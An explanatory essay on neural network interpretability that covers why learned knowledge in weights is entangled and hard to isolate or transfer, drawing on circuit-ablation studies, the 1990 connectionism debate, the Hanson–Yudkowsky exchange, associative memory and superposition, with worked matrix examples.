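# Why knowledge in neural network weights is hard to inspect, reuse or share

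## What weights store and how to tell whether a piece has been isolated

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output through long chains of multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. A training procedure starts with random weights and adjusts them, example after example, until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Training changes nothing else, so whatever the network has learned, such as the capital of France or Portuguese grammar, must be in the weights.

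Anyone can copy a whole file of weights, but it is hard to work with only a piece of it, for example to look up what the network has learned about one subject or to transfer one skill to another network. This is easy in a database, where each row has an address and a user can read it, delete it or copy it into another table without changing the other rows. A function in a computer program is a little less independent, since it may call other functions, but its code names them, so a programmer can copy them too. A weight file has no such rows or names. It may still have separable parts, but finding out takes experiments, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as having separated a part.

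### Layers, weights and activations

A network works in layers. Each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies it by a weight matrix (a table of learned numbers) and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result:

$$y = \sigma(Wx + b)$$

Here $x$ is the input vector, $W$ the weight matrix, $b$ a vector of learned offsets and $\sigma$ the nonlinearity. A common choice for $\sigma$, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Without a nonlinearity, a single layer could replace the whole stack, because multiplying by two matrices in turn is the same as multiplying by a single matrix.

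A layer with two inputs and two outputs is small enough to work through by hand. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = 0.$$

The input (1, 3) gives (−1, 4), which ReLU turns into (0, 4). The input (3, 1) gives (5, 4). The same weights produce different outputs for the two inputs. Outputs like these are called activations. The network computes them for one input and then discards them, but it keeps the weights.

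The −1 in the top right corner lowers the first output when the second input is large, but we can't say more without knowing what that input and output represent. In a deep network, both are activations that depend on other layers. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the computer's memory. A weight is then something like a single machine instruction, which a reader can't interpret without knowing what the memory locations hold. People do reverse-engineer compiled programs, with effort, so the comparison also suggests that interpreting weights may be possible.

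Training sets the weights by a method called backpropagation. The network first computes its output with the weights held fixed (the forward pass). A loss function $L$ measures the error, and the method then works backwards through the layers to find how $L$ would change if each weight rose slightly. Every weight $w$ moves a small step, of size $\eta$, in the direction that lowers the error:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

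This rule depends only on error, so it does not favor keeping European capitals in one corner of a matrix and Portuguese verbs in another. *The Ups and Downs of Backprop Weights* (Chindemi and Grewe, 2026) uses the term weight entanglement for when different learned functions depend on overlapping weights. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on an already trained model with narrower data, such as legal contracts.

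Several studies have estimated how much a weight can hold. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of language models, from 500,000 to 1.5 billion weights, on datasets of increasing size, and found that memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier estimated about 2 bits, using made-up facts, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range. A random seven-digit telephone number carries about 23 bits, so even a fact this small would fill six or seven weights at 3.6 bits each. Because the estimates are averages over whole models, they don't show whether the bits of one telephone number are stored in adjacent weights or spread across millions of weights that also serve other purposes.

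### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence concerns transformers, the design behind ChatGPT, Claude and nearly every other current language model. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and keeps a running vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running vector the residual stream and described the whole model in terms of it. Each layer takes its input from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. For one block of a transformer, leaving out some normalisation steps,

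$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

The first term that a block adds comes from its attention heads, which carry information between positions. For position $t$, a head computes how strongly to draw on each position $t'$ up to that point, a number $A_{t,t'}$, and adds a transformed copy of what the stream holds there:

$$\Delta h_t = \sum_{t'} A_{t,t'} \, W_O W_V h_{t'}$$

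The second term comes from an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each position separately. It applies a second matrix to the output of the layer from the worked example, giving $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. Researchers call the entries of the middle vector, $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$, neurons. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that attention routes information, while MLP layers transform it and often supply stored facts.

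The four blocks of the small character-by-character language model in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) contain about 7.1 million weights. Each block has six attention heads and 1,536 MLP neurons, and the model's stream is 384 numbers wide. Attention uses four 384-by-384 matrices per block, or about 590,000 weights, and the MLP uses twice as many. Mistral-Large, one of the open models whose dimensions *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists, has 123 billion weights, with 88 layers, 96 heads per layer and about 2.5 million MLP neurons in total. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) counts 748 billion weights in an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

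All of these are components, places where computation happens, and anyone can identify them from the model's architecture. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes them from features, which are hypotheses about the variables a model uses. The distinction matters because a piece of knowledge need not correspond to a single component. A researcher who claims to have found a piece of knowledge may point to a head, a few hundred neurons, a subnetwork (a subset of the weights or units, with the rest switched off), or a direction in the residual stream that doesn't match any single neuron.

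### Inspecting, reusing and sharing

People want separable knowledge for three reasons, which are easy to confuse. Inspecting means examining a network's internals to work out what it has learned, rather than asking it questions and trusting the answers. Reusing means using or changing one learned ability within the same model without changing the others; correcting an out-of-date fact is an example. Sharing means adding the ability to a second model with its own weights.

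Success at one of these is only weak evidence of success at the others. Someone inspecting a network may be satisfied with a part that could never run alone. An engineer who moves a skill between models needs it to work in the new model and may not care how it works. Because "the knowledge has been isolated" can mean several things, it helps to split it into claims that an experiment could refute.

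### Five tests of isolation

If someone claims that a certain part of a network holds its knowledge of capital cities, there are five things to check. House wiring can illustrate each one.

1. *Necessity*: removing the part removes the knowledge. An electrician switches off a breaker and the kitchen lamp goes dark.
2. *Selectivity*: little else changes. The main switch would also put out the lamp, but it would stop the fridge too.
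3. *Sufficiency*: the part does the job with the rest switched off. The lamp still lights when its own breaker is the only one on.
4. *Stability*: repeated searches, new contexts and new training runs lead to the same part. Two electricians, on different days, label the same breaker "kitchen lamp".
5. *Portability*: the part works in another model. The bulb lights up in the neighbour's lamp, if the socket fits.

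Barez and colleagues put the first three into formulas. Let $M$ be the model's score on a task and $S$ the part in question. Then

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{without } S)}{M(\text{whole})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(S \text{ alone})}{M(\text{whole})}.$$

They measure selectivity, which they call specificity, by dividing the effect of removing $S$ on the target task by the sum of the removal's effects on that task and a set of control tasks. They measure stability by how well the results of repeated searches agree. Chindemi and Grewe similarly ask that the link between a function and its weights hold across contexts, and that ablating those weights impair that function while leaving unrelated ones largely intact. Neither work includes a test for portability, presumably because it matters only to someone who wants to use the part elsewhere.

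Removing part of a network is usually called ablation, and there are several ways to do it. The simplest is to set the part's activations to zero, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning inside a network. Substituting the average activation is slightly better, and they generally recommend activations from a run on a different, carefully chosen prompt. For example, a model should continue "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Zeroing a component might spoil the answer because the component responds to the text being in English. Replacing its activations with those from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but not the language, so any damage has to do with the landmark. Two researchers who ablate the same component in different ways can therefore both be correct even if they report different degrees of necessity.

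### Passing one test and failing another

Necessity is the easiest test to pass, and arguably the one that has misled people most. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, searched five language models of two to four billion weights for the parts responsible for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they picked the 10% of attention heads and MLP layers with the highest importance scores. They defined the task's circuit as the heads and layers picked in at least half of the examples. Any damage lowers a model's score, so they compared zeroing the circuit with zeroing a random set containing the same number of heads and MLP layers. For most tasks, zeroing the circuit lowered the score more.

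Then they zeroed the circuits of the *other* tasks. On average, this lowered accuracy nearly as much as zeroing the task's own circuit. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one search method and 5.4 with another. The circuits were largely made up of the same components, which the models seem to need for all the tasks. In one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of those were entire MLP layers.

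When Li and Subramani repeated the work with individual neurons, the circuits were more selective but less stable. Removing a task's own circuit lowered performance on that task by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's circuit. But with the first search method, a task's circuit covered a median of only 3.9% of the neurons important for a single example, compared with 88.6% of the important components. The two search methods also disagreed, even on whole components. Their circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (shared members divided by all members), while the first method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Changing the search method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did, which makes it harder to treat a circuit as a fact about the model.

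Necessity and sufficiency can differ for a simpler reason, which Heimersheim and Nanda explain with logic gates. If an output needs both A and B, removing either one breaks it, though neither can produce it alone. If either can produce the output alone, removing just one changes nothing. The second case occurs in real transformers, where researchers have found backup heads that become active when an ablation disables the head that normally performs the task. In one measurement, the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution, so the ablation made an important head look minor.

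A component can appear sufficient even when it depends on other components. In a common experiment, the researcher runs the model on a corrupted prompt, restores the correct activation of one component, and checks whether the right answer returns. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a later neuron that responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's activation brings back "Prize", but the neuron needs the head to produce that activation itself. The third test is stricter because it switches off the rest of the model. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour.

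A subnetwork can reproduce a behavior perfectly without being the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could test every possible subnetwork. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Many different subnetworks reproduced it without error, and for each of these, several incompatible accounts of what its neurons were doing fitted equally well. Language models are far larger, but it would be surprising if having billions more weights made such duplicates rarer.

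Something like this does seem to happen in larger models. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a claim that a handful of neurons signal when a language model is making up an answer. From the 348,160 MLP neurons in Google's Gemma 3 4B, a classifier picked nine whose activity distinguished correct answers to trivia questions from invented ones fairly well (a score of 0.81, where guessing gets 0.5). Zeroing the nine lowered the share of correct answers from 49.6% to 47.2%. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so only about one point of the drop was specific to the chosen neurons. When the team refitted the classifier on resampled data, the selections overlapped by only 0.45 to 0.69, depending on the set of questions. Of the 22 neurons selected across three such sets, 19 were closely correlated with a neuron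 that was left out, and a classifier of this kind keeps one of several correlated neurons more or less arbitrarily. The results are good evidence that the model carries a signal about its own reliability, but they don't show well that the signal is located in those nine neurons.

The selection was not pure noise, though, because three of the neurons turned up again in MedGemma, a medical model from the same family, which is far more overlap than chance would produce. Neuron 4,146 of layer 16 can have the same role in both models only because they are related. Neuron numbers don't correspond between models trained separately. As Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, reordering the neurons of a hidden layer, and the next matrix to match, gives a network with different weights that computes exactly the same function. A single MLP layer of the small model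 above has 1,536 neurons, and the number of possible orderings has more than 4,200 digits.

The residual stream allows a continuous version of this. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that touches it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. If $R$ is a rotation, the stream $h$ becomes $Rh$, and each matrix $W$ that takes input from it becomes $WR^{\top}$. Since $WR^{\top}Rh = Wh$, every layer receives the same input as before, although almost all the stored numbers have changed. A researcher could therefore train a model ten times, show that a part doing the same job is necessary, selective and sufficient in every run, and still get nonsense after pasting its weights from one run into another. The pasted matrices would take their input from directions that represent something else in the new model.

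## The argument that knowledge in weights cannot be divided or traded

Philosophers and AI theorists were arguing that a network contains no separate pieces of knowledge long before anyone could test the claim on a large network. The essay *Reading Made-Up Minds* traces the objection from the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, in 1988, to the phrase "giant inscrutable matrices", which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used more than thirty years later. It also points out that although nobody can write a large network's weights by hand, it doesn't follow that nobody can understand them.

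The argument has two forms. Within a single network, it runs as follows:

1. Each weight helps to store many items of knowledge.
2. Each item depends on many weights.
3. So no set of weights stores one item and nothing else.
4. So no set of weights means anything apart from the rest, and nobody can read, remove or change one item alone.

Between two networks, it runs as follows:

1. Each network learns its own internal code.
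2. What a part means depends on the code of the network around it.
3. So a part of one network means nothing in another.
4. So a network can gain what another one knows only by learning it again.

Either form of the argument could be right without the other. Two copies of one network encode knowledge in the same way, even if that encoding is tangled. A network that stored each fact in its own neuron might still number its neurons differently from another network.

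### Sixteen sentences about animals, and a seventeenth

*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) is the classic statement of the within-network form of the argument. The three philosophers asked what would become of the ordinary notion of a belief if connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks, succeeded. They took no position on whether it would.

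People usually talk about beliefs as separate items. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau may conclude that the butler is lying because he knows that the hotel is closed, or because he knows that the train isn't running, and most people assume there is a fact about which belief led him to that conclusion. Ramsey and his co-authors called this assumption propositional modularity: beliefs have meanings, they cause behaviour and other beliefs, and each can be gained, lost or have effects without the others. Older computer models of memory fitted this assumption well. In a semantic network, each proposition has its own node with labelled links to concepts, so a programmer can delete one proposition and leave the rest.

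For contrast, they trained a small neural network, Network A, to judge whether sentences such as "Dogs have fur" were true. Each sentence was entered as sixteen binary digits, eight for the animal and eight for the property. The code for dogs was 11000011 and the code for fur was 00001111. The sixteen inputs fed four hidden units (the neurons of the middle layer), which fed a single output, so the network had 68 weights and five offsets. Backpropagation adjusted the weights and offsets until the output was above 0.9 for each of ten true sentences and below 0.1 for each of six false ones. The network then judged two new sentences correctly, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales". Some critics, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, doubted that a network like this could learn a few thousand propositions, but language models have since settled that doubt.

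Ramsey and colleagues argued that the knowledge that dogs have fur has no particular location in Network A. The network uses many weights and hidden units to produce every answer, and each weight affects its answers to many sentences. In their view, it "simply makes no sense to ask" whether the stored form of one proposition contributed to a given answer.

The input codes make the overlap easy to see. "Dogs have fur" switches on eight inputs, so 32 first-layer weights carry a signal. The code for fleas, 00111111, has a 1 wherever the code for fur has one, so the same 32 weights also carry a signal for "Dogs have fleas". Changing any of them changes the sums for both sentences. But some of this overlap came from the codes that the experimenters chose. With a separate input for each animal and each property, the sentences would have shared fewer first-layer weights, although they would all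 still have used the same four hidden units.

Next they trained Network B on the same sixteen sentences and one more, "Fish have eggs". They described the differences between A and B as "many and widespread", and found that no part of B corresponded to the new fact. If networks stored facts separately, B should have looked like A with something added. They also argued that indefinitely many networks could store the fact that dogs have fur, and that these networks would have nothing in common that can be described in terms of weights and units.

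This comparison is weaker than it looks. If B started from different random weights, some of the differences had nothing to do with fish, and training two networks on A's sixteen sentences would also have produced differences. Some may not have reflected any difference in what the networks did, since the four hidden units can be arranged in 24 orders without changing any answer. The comparison does show that nobody could find the seventeenth fact by comparing the two lists of numbers.

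### A hidden code, and beliefs that outlast their use

Ramsey and colleagues conceded more in reply to one objection than later users of the argument tend to. The objection was that a network might store facts separately in a way that is hard to see. A word processor, for example, can scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses. The sentence would be hard to find by looking through the memory, but someone who understood the system could erase that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues granted that a network might work like this and that they had no argument to rule it out. They wrote that "our argument would be seriously undermined" if someone discovered such a code, but they thought it was up to critics to show that one was likely. That was reasonable in 1990, but it makes the argument a prediction that researchers will not find such a code.

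Another objection is that a network's beliefs are its activation patterns. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. These values mark a point in four-dimensional space that belongs to that sentence, and on this view, that point is the belief. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last even when nobody is using them. A person may have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it today, but a network has only one activation pattern at a time, and only while the input is present.

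Some critics then proposed that the belief is the network's *disposition* to produce the pattern, which does last. The reply was that these dispositions are not separate enough to be beliefs. The same weights underlie all of them, so we cannot say that one contributed to a particular answer while another did not, as we can with Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train.

The kangaroo reply seems right as an account of belief. It matters less to someone who only wants to inspect a network, since it is enough for them if a fact is readable whenever the network uses it. Activations already showed readable categories at the time. NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English, had no unit for vowels or for consonants, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it developed a characteristic pattern across all its hidden units for each. The reply still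 holds for reuse and sharing. Four activation values disappear with the input, so anyone who wants to correct a fact permanently or give it to another network still has to deal with the weights.

### Whether overlap rules out separate parts

The published objections mostly go after the logic. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, set the argument out in steps and accepted that many networks have no discrete part for each proposition. But the next step, that the stored form of a single proposition therefore has no effects of its own, does not follow. It needs the extra premise that only a discrete, identifiable structure can cause anything, and Ramsey and colleagues never argued for that. Egan's comparison is with genetics. A gene can cause sickle-cell anaemia even if the chemical structure that makes up the gene is not a natural unit for biochemists. (It is an unlucky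 example, since biochemists had traced the disease to a single changed amino acid in the 1950s, but the logic doesn't depend on it.)

Forster and Saidel built a counterexample in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994). They read their opponents as assuming that when the units and connections that store one item are active, every other item stored in them must be active too. According to Egan, one can add or delete a single representation in their very simple network, even though the network stores it in a distributed way.

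Four weights are enough to show how this is possible. Suppose that the input (1, 1) stands for France and should produce (4, 2), for Paris, while (1, −1) stands for Italy and should produce (2, 6), for Rome. One matrix does both jobs:

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}}_{\text{Paris}} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 3 & -3 \end{pmatrix}}_{\text{Rome}} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 4 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

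Every weight in the matrix on the right helps store both facts, and setting any of them to zero makes both answers wrong. But subtracting the Paris matrix removes Paris completely, and Italy still produces exactly (2, 6). The first three steps of the within-network argument hold, but the last fails because a part of a matrix need not be a set of its entries. The part here is a rank-one component, the simplest kind of matrix, which responds to one input direction, produces one output direction, and contributes to every entry of the full matrix.

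The example relies on three favorable conditions, none of which is guaranteed in a trained network. First, the codes for France and Italy are perpendicular, so retrieving one fact does not bring in any of the other. Second, the computation is linear. Third, the two pieces were known in advance. Someone who had only the finished matrix could split it into two rank-one components in infinitely many ways, most of which have nothing to do with capitals. The example therefore shows that facts with overlapping storage can be separable, but not how often this happens.

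A defender of the 1990 argument can answer that a fact one can subtract so cleanly was never distributed, but local in different coordinates. This is a fair point about the word "distributed", but a defender who makes it concedes that the fact about Paris can be deleted once someone has worked out those coordinates. Parameter decomposition, a recent family of methods, searches trained weight matrices for sums of this kind.

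### Trading content between separate minds

Pasting the Paris matrix into another network would help only if (1, 1) also stood for France there. Yudkowsky raised a similar problem in 2008, in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. They disagreed about whether a single AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake the whole world. If AIs could trade knowledge and skills, the gains would spread, and the AIs and the economy would advance together.

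Yudkowsky thought AI systems were unlikely to trade "cognitive content". AI researchers did not buy it ready-made and plug it into their systems. At most, they took a standard dataset and had the new system learn everything from it again. *Shared AI Wins* (Hanson, 2008) quotes him as saying that if two AIs see an apple for the first time and each forms its own concept of it, "their thoughts are effectively written in a different language". He found it hard to imagine any two of the designs shown at conferences on general AI exchanging content directly.

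Hanson replied that this is how young technologies usually look. They arrive in many styles (he mentioned steam-powered cars and pneumatic tube mail), then converge as people learn what works and the popular approach benefits from its own popularity. Visionaries at a conference choose incompatible designs, but companies selling software try much harder to match standards and share code. He said the whole point of Cyc, a long-running project to build a large store of common-sense knowledge for computers, was that AI researchers neglect sharing because papers interest them more than working systems. Groups that share standards can pool their improvements, and loners who start from scratch rarely beat them. He added that an AI would need a great deal of content, and called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data fed into the right mathematical architecture.

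In the comments, Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby gets raw data. Hanson answered that a baby also inherits information about which patterns to expect and attend to, and then learns from adults who direct its attention and tell it things. By content he meant anything in a system that helps it focus its attention well, not mainly facts like Paris being the capital of France. Such content is harder to trade because a buyer can check a fact by asking a question, but it is much less obvious how to check whether a habit of attention has transferred intact.

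Eighteen years later, Hanson and Yudkowsky have each turned out to be right about something. The field converged on a standard architecture, the transformer, much as Hanson's history of technology suggests. But models with this architecture still don't share a code, because training can put the same computation into differently ordered neurons or a rotated residual stream. Yudkowsky had blamed the diversity of architectures, and he wasn't thinking of neural networks as the way to build AI. In a dialogue he published the day after Hanson's post, he says he is "emphatically not" using them. For neural networks, the between-network argument is therefore stronger than his, since it holds even for two models with the same design and training data. Developers who train a model from scratch also do more or less what Yudkowsky described, starting from a large collection of text and repeating the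 learning. Hanson's remark about raw data now looks less accurate, although that text is arguably a large part of what he called the "vast human content heritage".

### Whether two codes can be compared

Philosophers had already debated private codes in the 1990s, in terms closer to the mathematics of networks. Paul Churchland had proposed that a concept is a position in a many-dimensional space and that concepts with similar meanings have similar positions. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, objected that this defines similarity only between concepts in the same space. Suppose one person's concept of Nebraska includes its distance from Guadalajara, and another person has never heard of Guadalajara. The second person's space lacks a dimension that the first person's space has, and the theory gives no way to measure how similar their concepts of Nebraska are.

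Churchland answered with an experiment by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, who compared distances instead of positions. Write $h_i$ for a network's hidden activations on input $i$. The distance between the activations for two inputs doesn't depend on how the network numbers its neurons, and a rotation $R$ leaves it unchanged:

$$\lVert R h_i - R h_j \rVert = \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert$$

A researcher can therefore calculate the distance for every pair of inputs in each of two networks and check whether the same pairs are close together in both. This works even if one network has five hidden units and the other fifty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, networks with different structures that had learned the same task were strongly similar by this measure.

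Fodor and Lepore were not persuaded. They argued that the dimensions in these networks are neurons, whereas the dimensions of a concept are properties of things in the world, so it takes a further argument to show that similar neural states have similar meanings. Things are also similar only in particular respects, and a landscape with a hungry tiger in it may be very similar to one without, even though the tiger is what a mind most needs to notice.

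That warning also applies to transplants, since two networks can match on thousands of distances and still differ in the one respect that a transplanted part relies on. Still, the experiment weakens the between-network argument, which depends on the codes being so different that they can't be translated. If the distances largely match, something like a rotation may turn one code into the other, and the networks' knowledge could then be traded.

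### The argument in 2026

In October 2026, Chindemi and Grewe restated the within-network problem for modern networks as an engineering fault. Their definition of weight entanglement includes the consequence of the overlap, which is that nobody can reliably identify, select or change the weights behind one part of what the network does. They compare such a network to an electric motor in which every piece of metal serves as bearing, sensor and controller at once, so repairing one function would mean retuning or rebuilding the whole motor.

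Entangled networks lack *functional parameter identifiability*, Chindemi and Grewe's term for a stable, testable link between a functional component and its weights. A functional component is a reusable part of what the network does, such as estimating motion in a video. They distinguish this link from which weights take part in a computation and which weights training is allowed to change, both of which are easier to observe. Backpropagation tends to tie those two together. If a network misjudges the speed of a car, every weight on an active path is eligible for an update, including weights that help it recognise the car.

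Their version drops much of what Ramsey and colleagues claimed. They welcome sharing, provided that the same component uses the same weights each time and different components remain separately accessible. They also propose a design called Vector Networks that might avoid entanglement. But they keep the point of the kangaroo example, that a readable pattern of activations does not by itself identify the weights that produce it. They also warn against treating lost behaviour as lost knowledge. In one study they cite, fine-tuning suppressed some of a language model's abilities, and translating the prompt into another language partly restored them, which suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights but was no longer being used.

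To refute the within-network argument, a researcher would have to take an ordinary trained network in which storage overlaps and find a part, such as a matrix like the one for Paris, that passes the tests of necessity, selectivity and stability for a single item. Chindemi and Grewe add the reverse test of retraining only that part and checking that only the intended behaviour changes. One clean success would disprove the claim that separation is impossible, but the everyday claim that most knowledge resists separation could still be true, and testing it would require a success rate over many items. Readable activations would count only against the idea that nothing inside a network has a meaning. A network built from the start to have separable parts would show that entanglement is avoidable, but it would not refute what Ramsey and colleagues said about networks that have it.

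Refuting the between-network argument requires passing the portability test with a receiving network that started from different random weights. The test can include a translation step, as long as the whole procedure takes less work than teaching the receiving network from scratch. Moving a skill between two models fine-tuned from the same base model would not refute the argument, because those models began with the same code. Training one model to imitate another's outputs would not refute it either, because the imitator learns everything again in its own code.

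## How training puts many things into the same weights

Ramsey and colleagues saw that every weight in their small network took part in many answers, but they did not ask why training had produced that arrangement. There are two likely reasons. A network may not have enough room to store everything separately, in which case any training method would produce overlap. Or it may have enough room, but training may not find an arrangement with less overlap. Better training could remove the overlap only in the second case.

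### A matrix as a memory

A weight matrix can act as a memory for facts. Each fact is a pair of vectors: a key $k$, which stands for the question, and a value $v$, which stands for the answer. Multiplying $v$ as a column by $k$ as a row gives a rank-one component, like the Paris matrix, and the memory is the sum of these components:

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

Teuvo Kohonen defined this kind of memory in 1972. According to *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026), researchers have since observed transformers using their weight matrices in this way when trained to recall facts. To retrieve a value, one multiplies $W$ by its key. If every key has length 1, the result is

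$$W k_j = v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i$$

The first term is the right answer. The other terms are crosstalk. Each is another stored value, scaled by the overlap between its key and the key in use. Perpendicular keys have an overlap of 0, so they produce no crosstalk.

Suppose a two-by-two matrix stores two facts, and each value happens to equal its key:

$$k_1 = v_1 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_2 = v_2 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

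$$v_1k_1^\top + v_2k_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The sum is the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged. Storing (1, 0) and (0, 1), each paired with itself, would have given the same matrix, as would any other perpendicular pair. Finding out which two facts were stored would require seeing which keys the rest of the network sends.

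As with Paris and Rome, setting the top-left entry to zero damages both facts, while subtracting $v_1k_1^\top$ removes only the first.

Now we add a third fact, with key $k_3 = (1, 0)$ and value $v_3 = (0, 1)$. At most two keys can be perpendicular in two dimensions, and $k_3$ has an overlap of 0.71 with each of the others. So $k_3$ retrieves its own value plus 0.71 of $v_1$ and 0.71 of $v_2$, which comes to (1, 1) instead of (0, 1). The answers for $k_1$ and $k_2$ are now wrong too, since each includes 0.71 of $v_3$.

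### Getting by with approximate answers

A network can often tolerate some crosstalk. A language model chooses its next token by scoring the candidates, so the right one only has to score highest. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) defines the task in this way: for every key $k$, the correct value $v$ must have the highest score $v \cdot Wk$. By this standard, the summed matrix still gets $k_1$ right, but it ties on $k_2$ and picks $v_1$ for $k_3$. A different matrix gets all three right:

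$$W = \begin{pmatrix}-1&3\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

| Key | Score of $v_1$ | Score of $v_2$ | Score of $v_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | **3.00** | −1.00 | 2.83 |
| $k_2$ | −3.00 | **−1.00** | −1.41 |
| $k_3$ | 0.00 | −1.41 | **1.00** |

The matrix now holds three facts, although it has room for only two perpendicular keys, and one fact can no longer be removed without affecting the others. Subtracting everything the matrix does in the direction of $k_1$ leaves the answer to $k_2$ alone, but it changes the winner for $k_3$ from $v_3$ to $v_2$. Any edit that changes the output for $k_1$ must also change the output for $k_2$ or $k_3$, because those two outputs together determine all four entries of the matrix. The other two winners lead by some margin, so an editor could still lower $v_1$'s score for $k_1$ below its rival's without changing them. That would make the matrix give a wrong answer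 to $k_1$, but it wouldn't delete the fact and leave everything else untouched.

Accepting approximate answers raises capacity a great deal. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds* cites a proof by Nichani and colleagues that, for random keys and values, the plain sum of outer products works when

$$d^2 \gg n(\log n)^4$$

where $d$ is the width of the matrix and $n$ the number of facts. Apart from the logarithms, which are far from negligible at realistic sizes, the number of facts can grow with the number of entries in the matrix and not just with its width. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) describes a similar result for shallow transformers that combine attention and MLP memories. Experiments agree: according to *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li found that storage grew almost in proportion to the number of weights.

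At the measured average of 3.6 bits per weight, one of the 384-by-384 attention matrices in the small character-by-character model described earlier would hold about 530,000 bits, enough for some 23,000 seven-digit telephone numbers. But the matrix has only 384 perpendicular directions for keys. If each telephone number had its own key, about 60 keys would have to share the space of each direction, whatever the training method.

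### More features than dimensions

Activations are crowded in the same way. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in activation space. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. The idea became popular with *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which trained tiny networks on tasks such as compressing five features into two numbers and then recovering them. A network kept only the two most important features when the features were usually active together, but it kept all five when each was rarely active, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

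There is a minimum price for this. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, use a result called the Welch bound: if $r$ features share $d$ dimensions and $r$ is larger than $d$, then

$$\text{mean squared overlap} \;\ge\; \frac{r-d}{d(r-1)}$$

For five features in two dimensions, the minimum mean squared overlap is 0.375, which the pentagon meets exactly. For 10,000 features in a stream 384 numbers wide, it is 0.0025, so a typical overlap can be as low as 0.05. A million features would raise that typical overlap only to 0.051, but many more features could interfere with any given one.

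Features can share dimensions because they are rarely active. Suppose that $s$ features are active at once and that each overlaps with a given other feature by 0.05, with a random sign. The crosstalk on that feature then adds up to roughly $0.05\sqrt{s}$. With ten active features, this is about 0.16, and a ReLU with a slightly negative offset can remove it. With all 10,000 active, it is 5, which would drown out a feature of strength 1. Few sentences involve Portuguese verbs, contract law and butterfly anatomy at once, so a language model can share dimensions among them with little interference.

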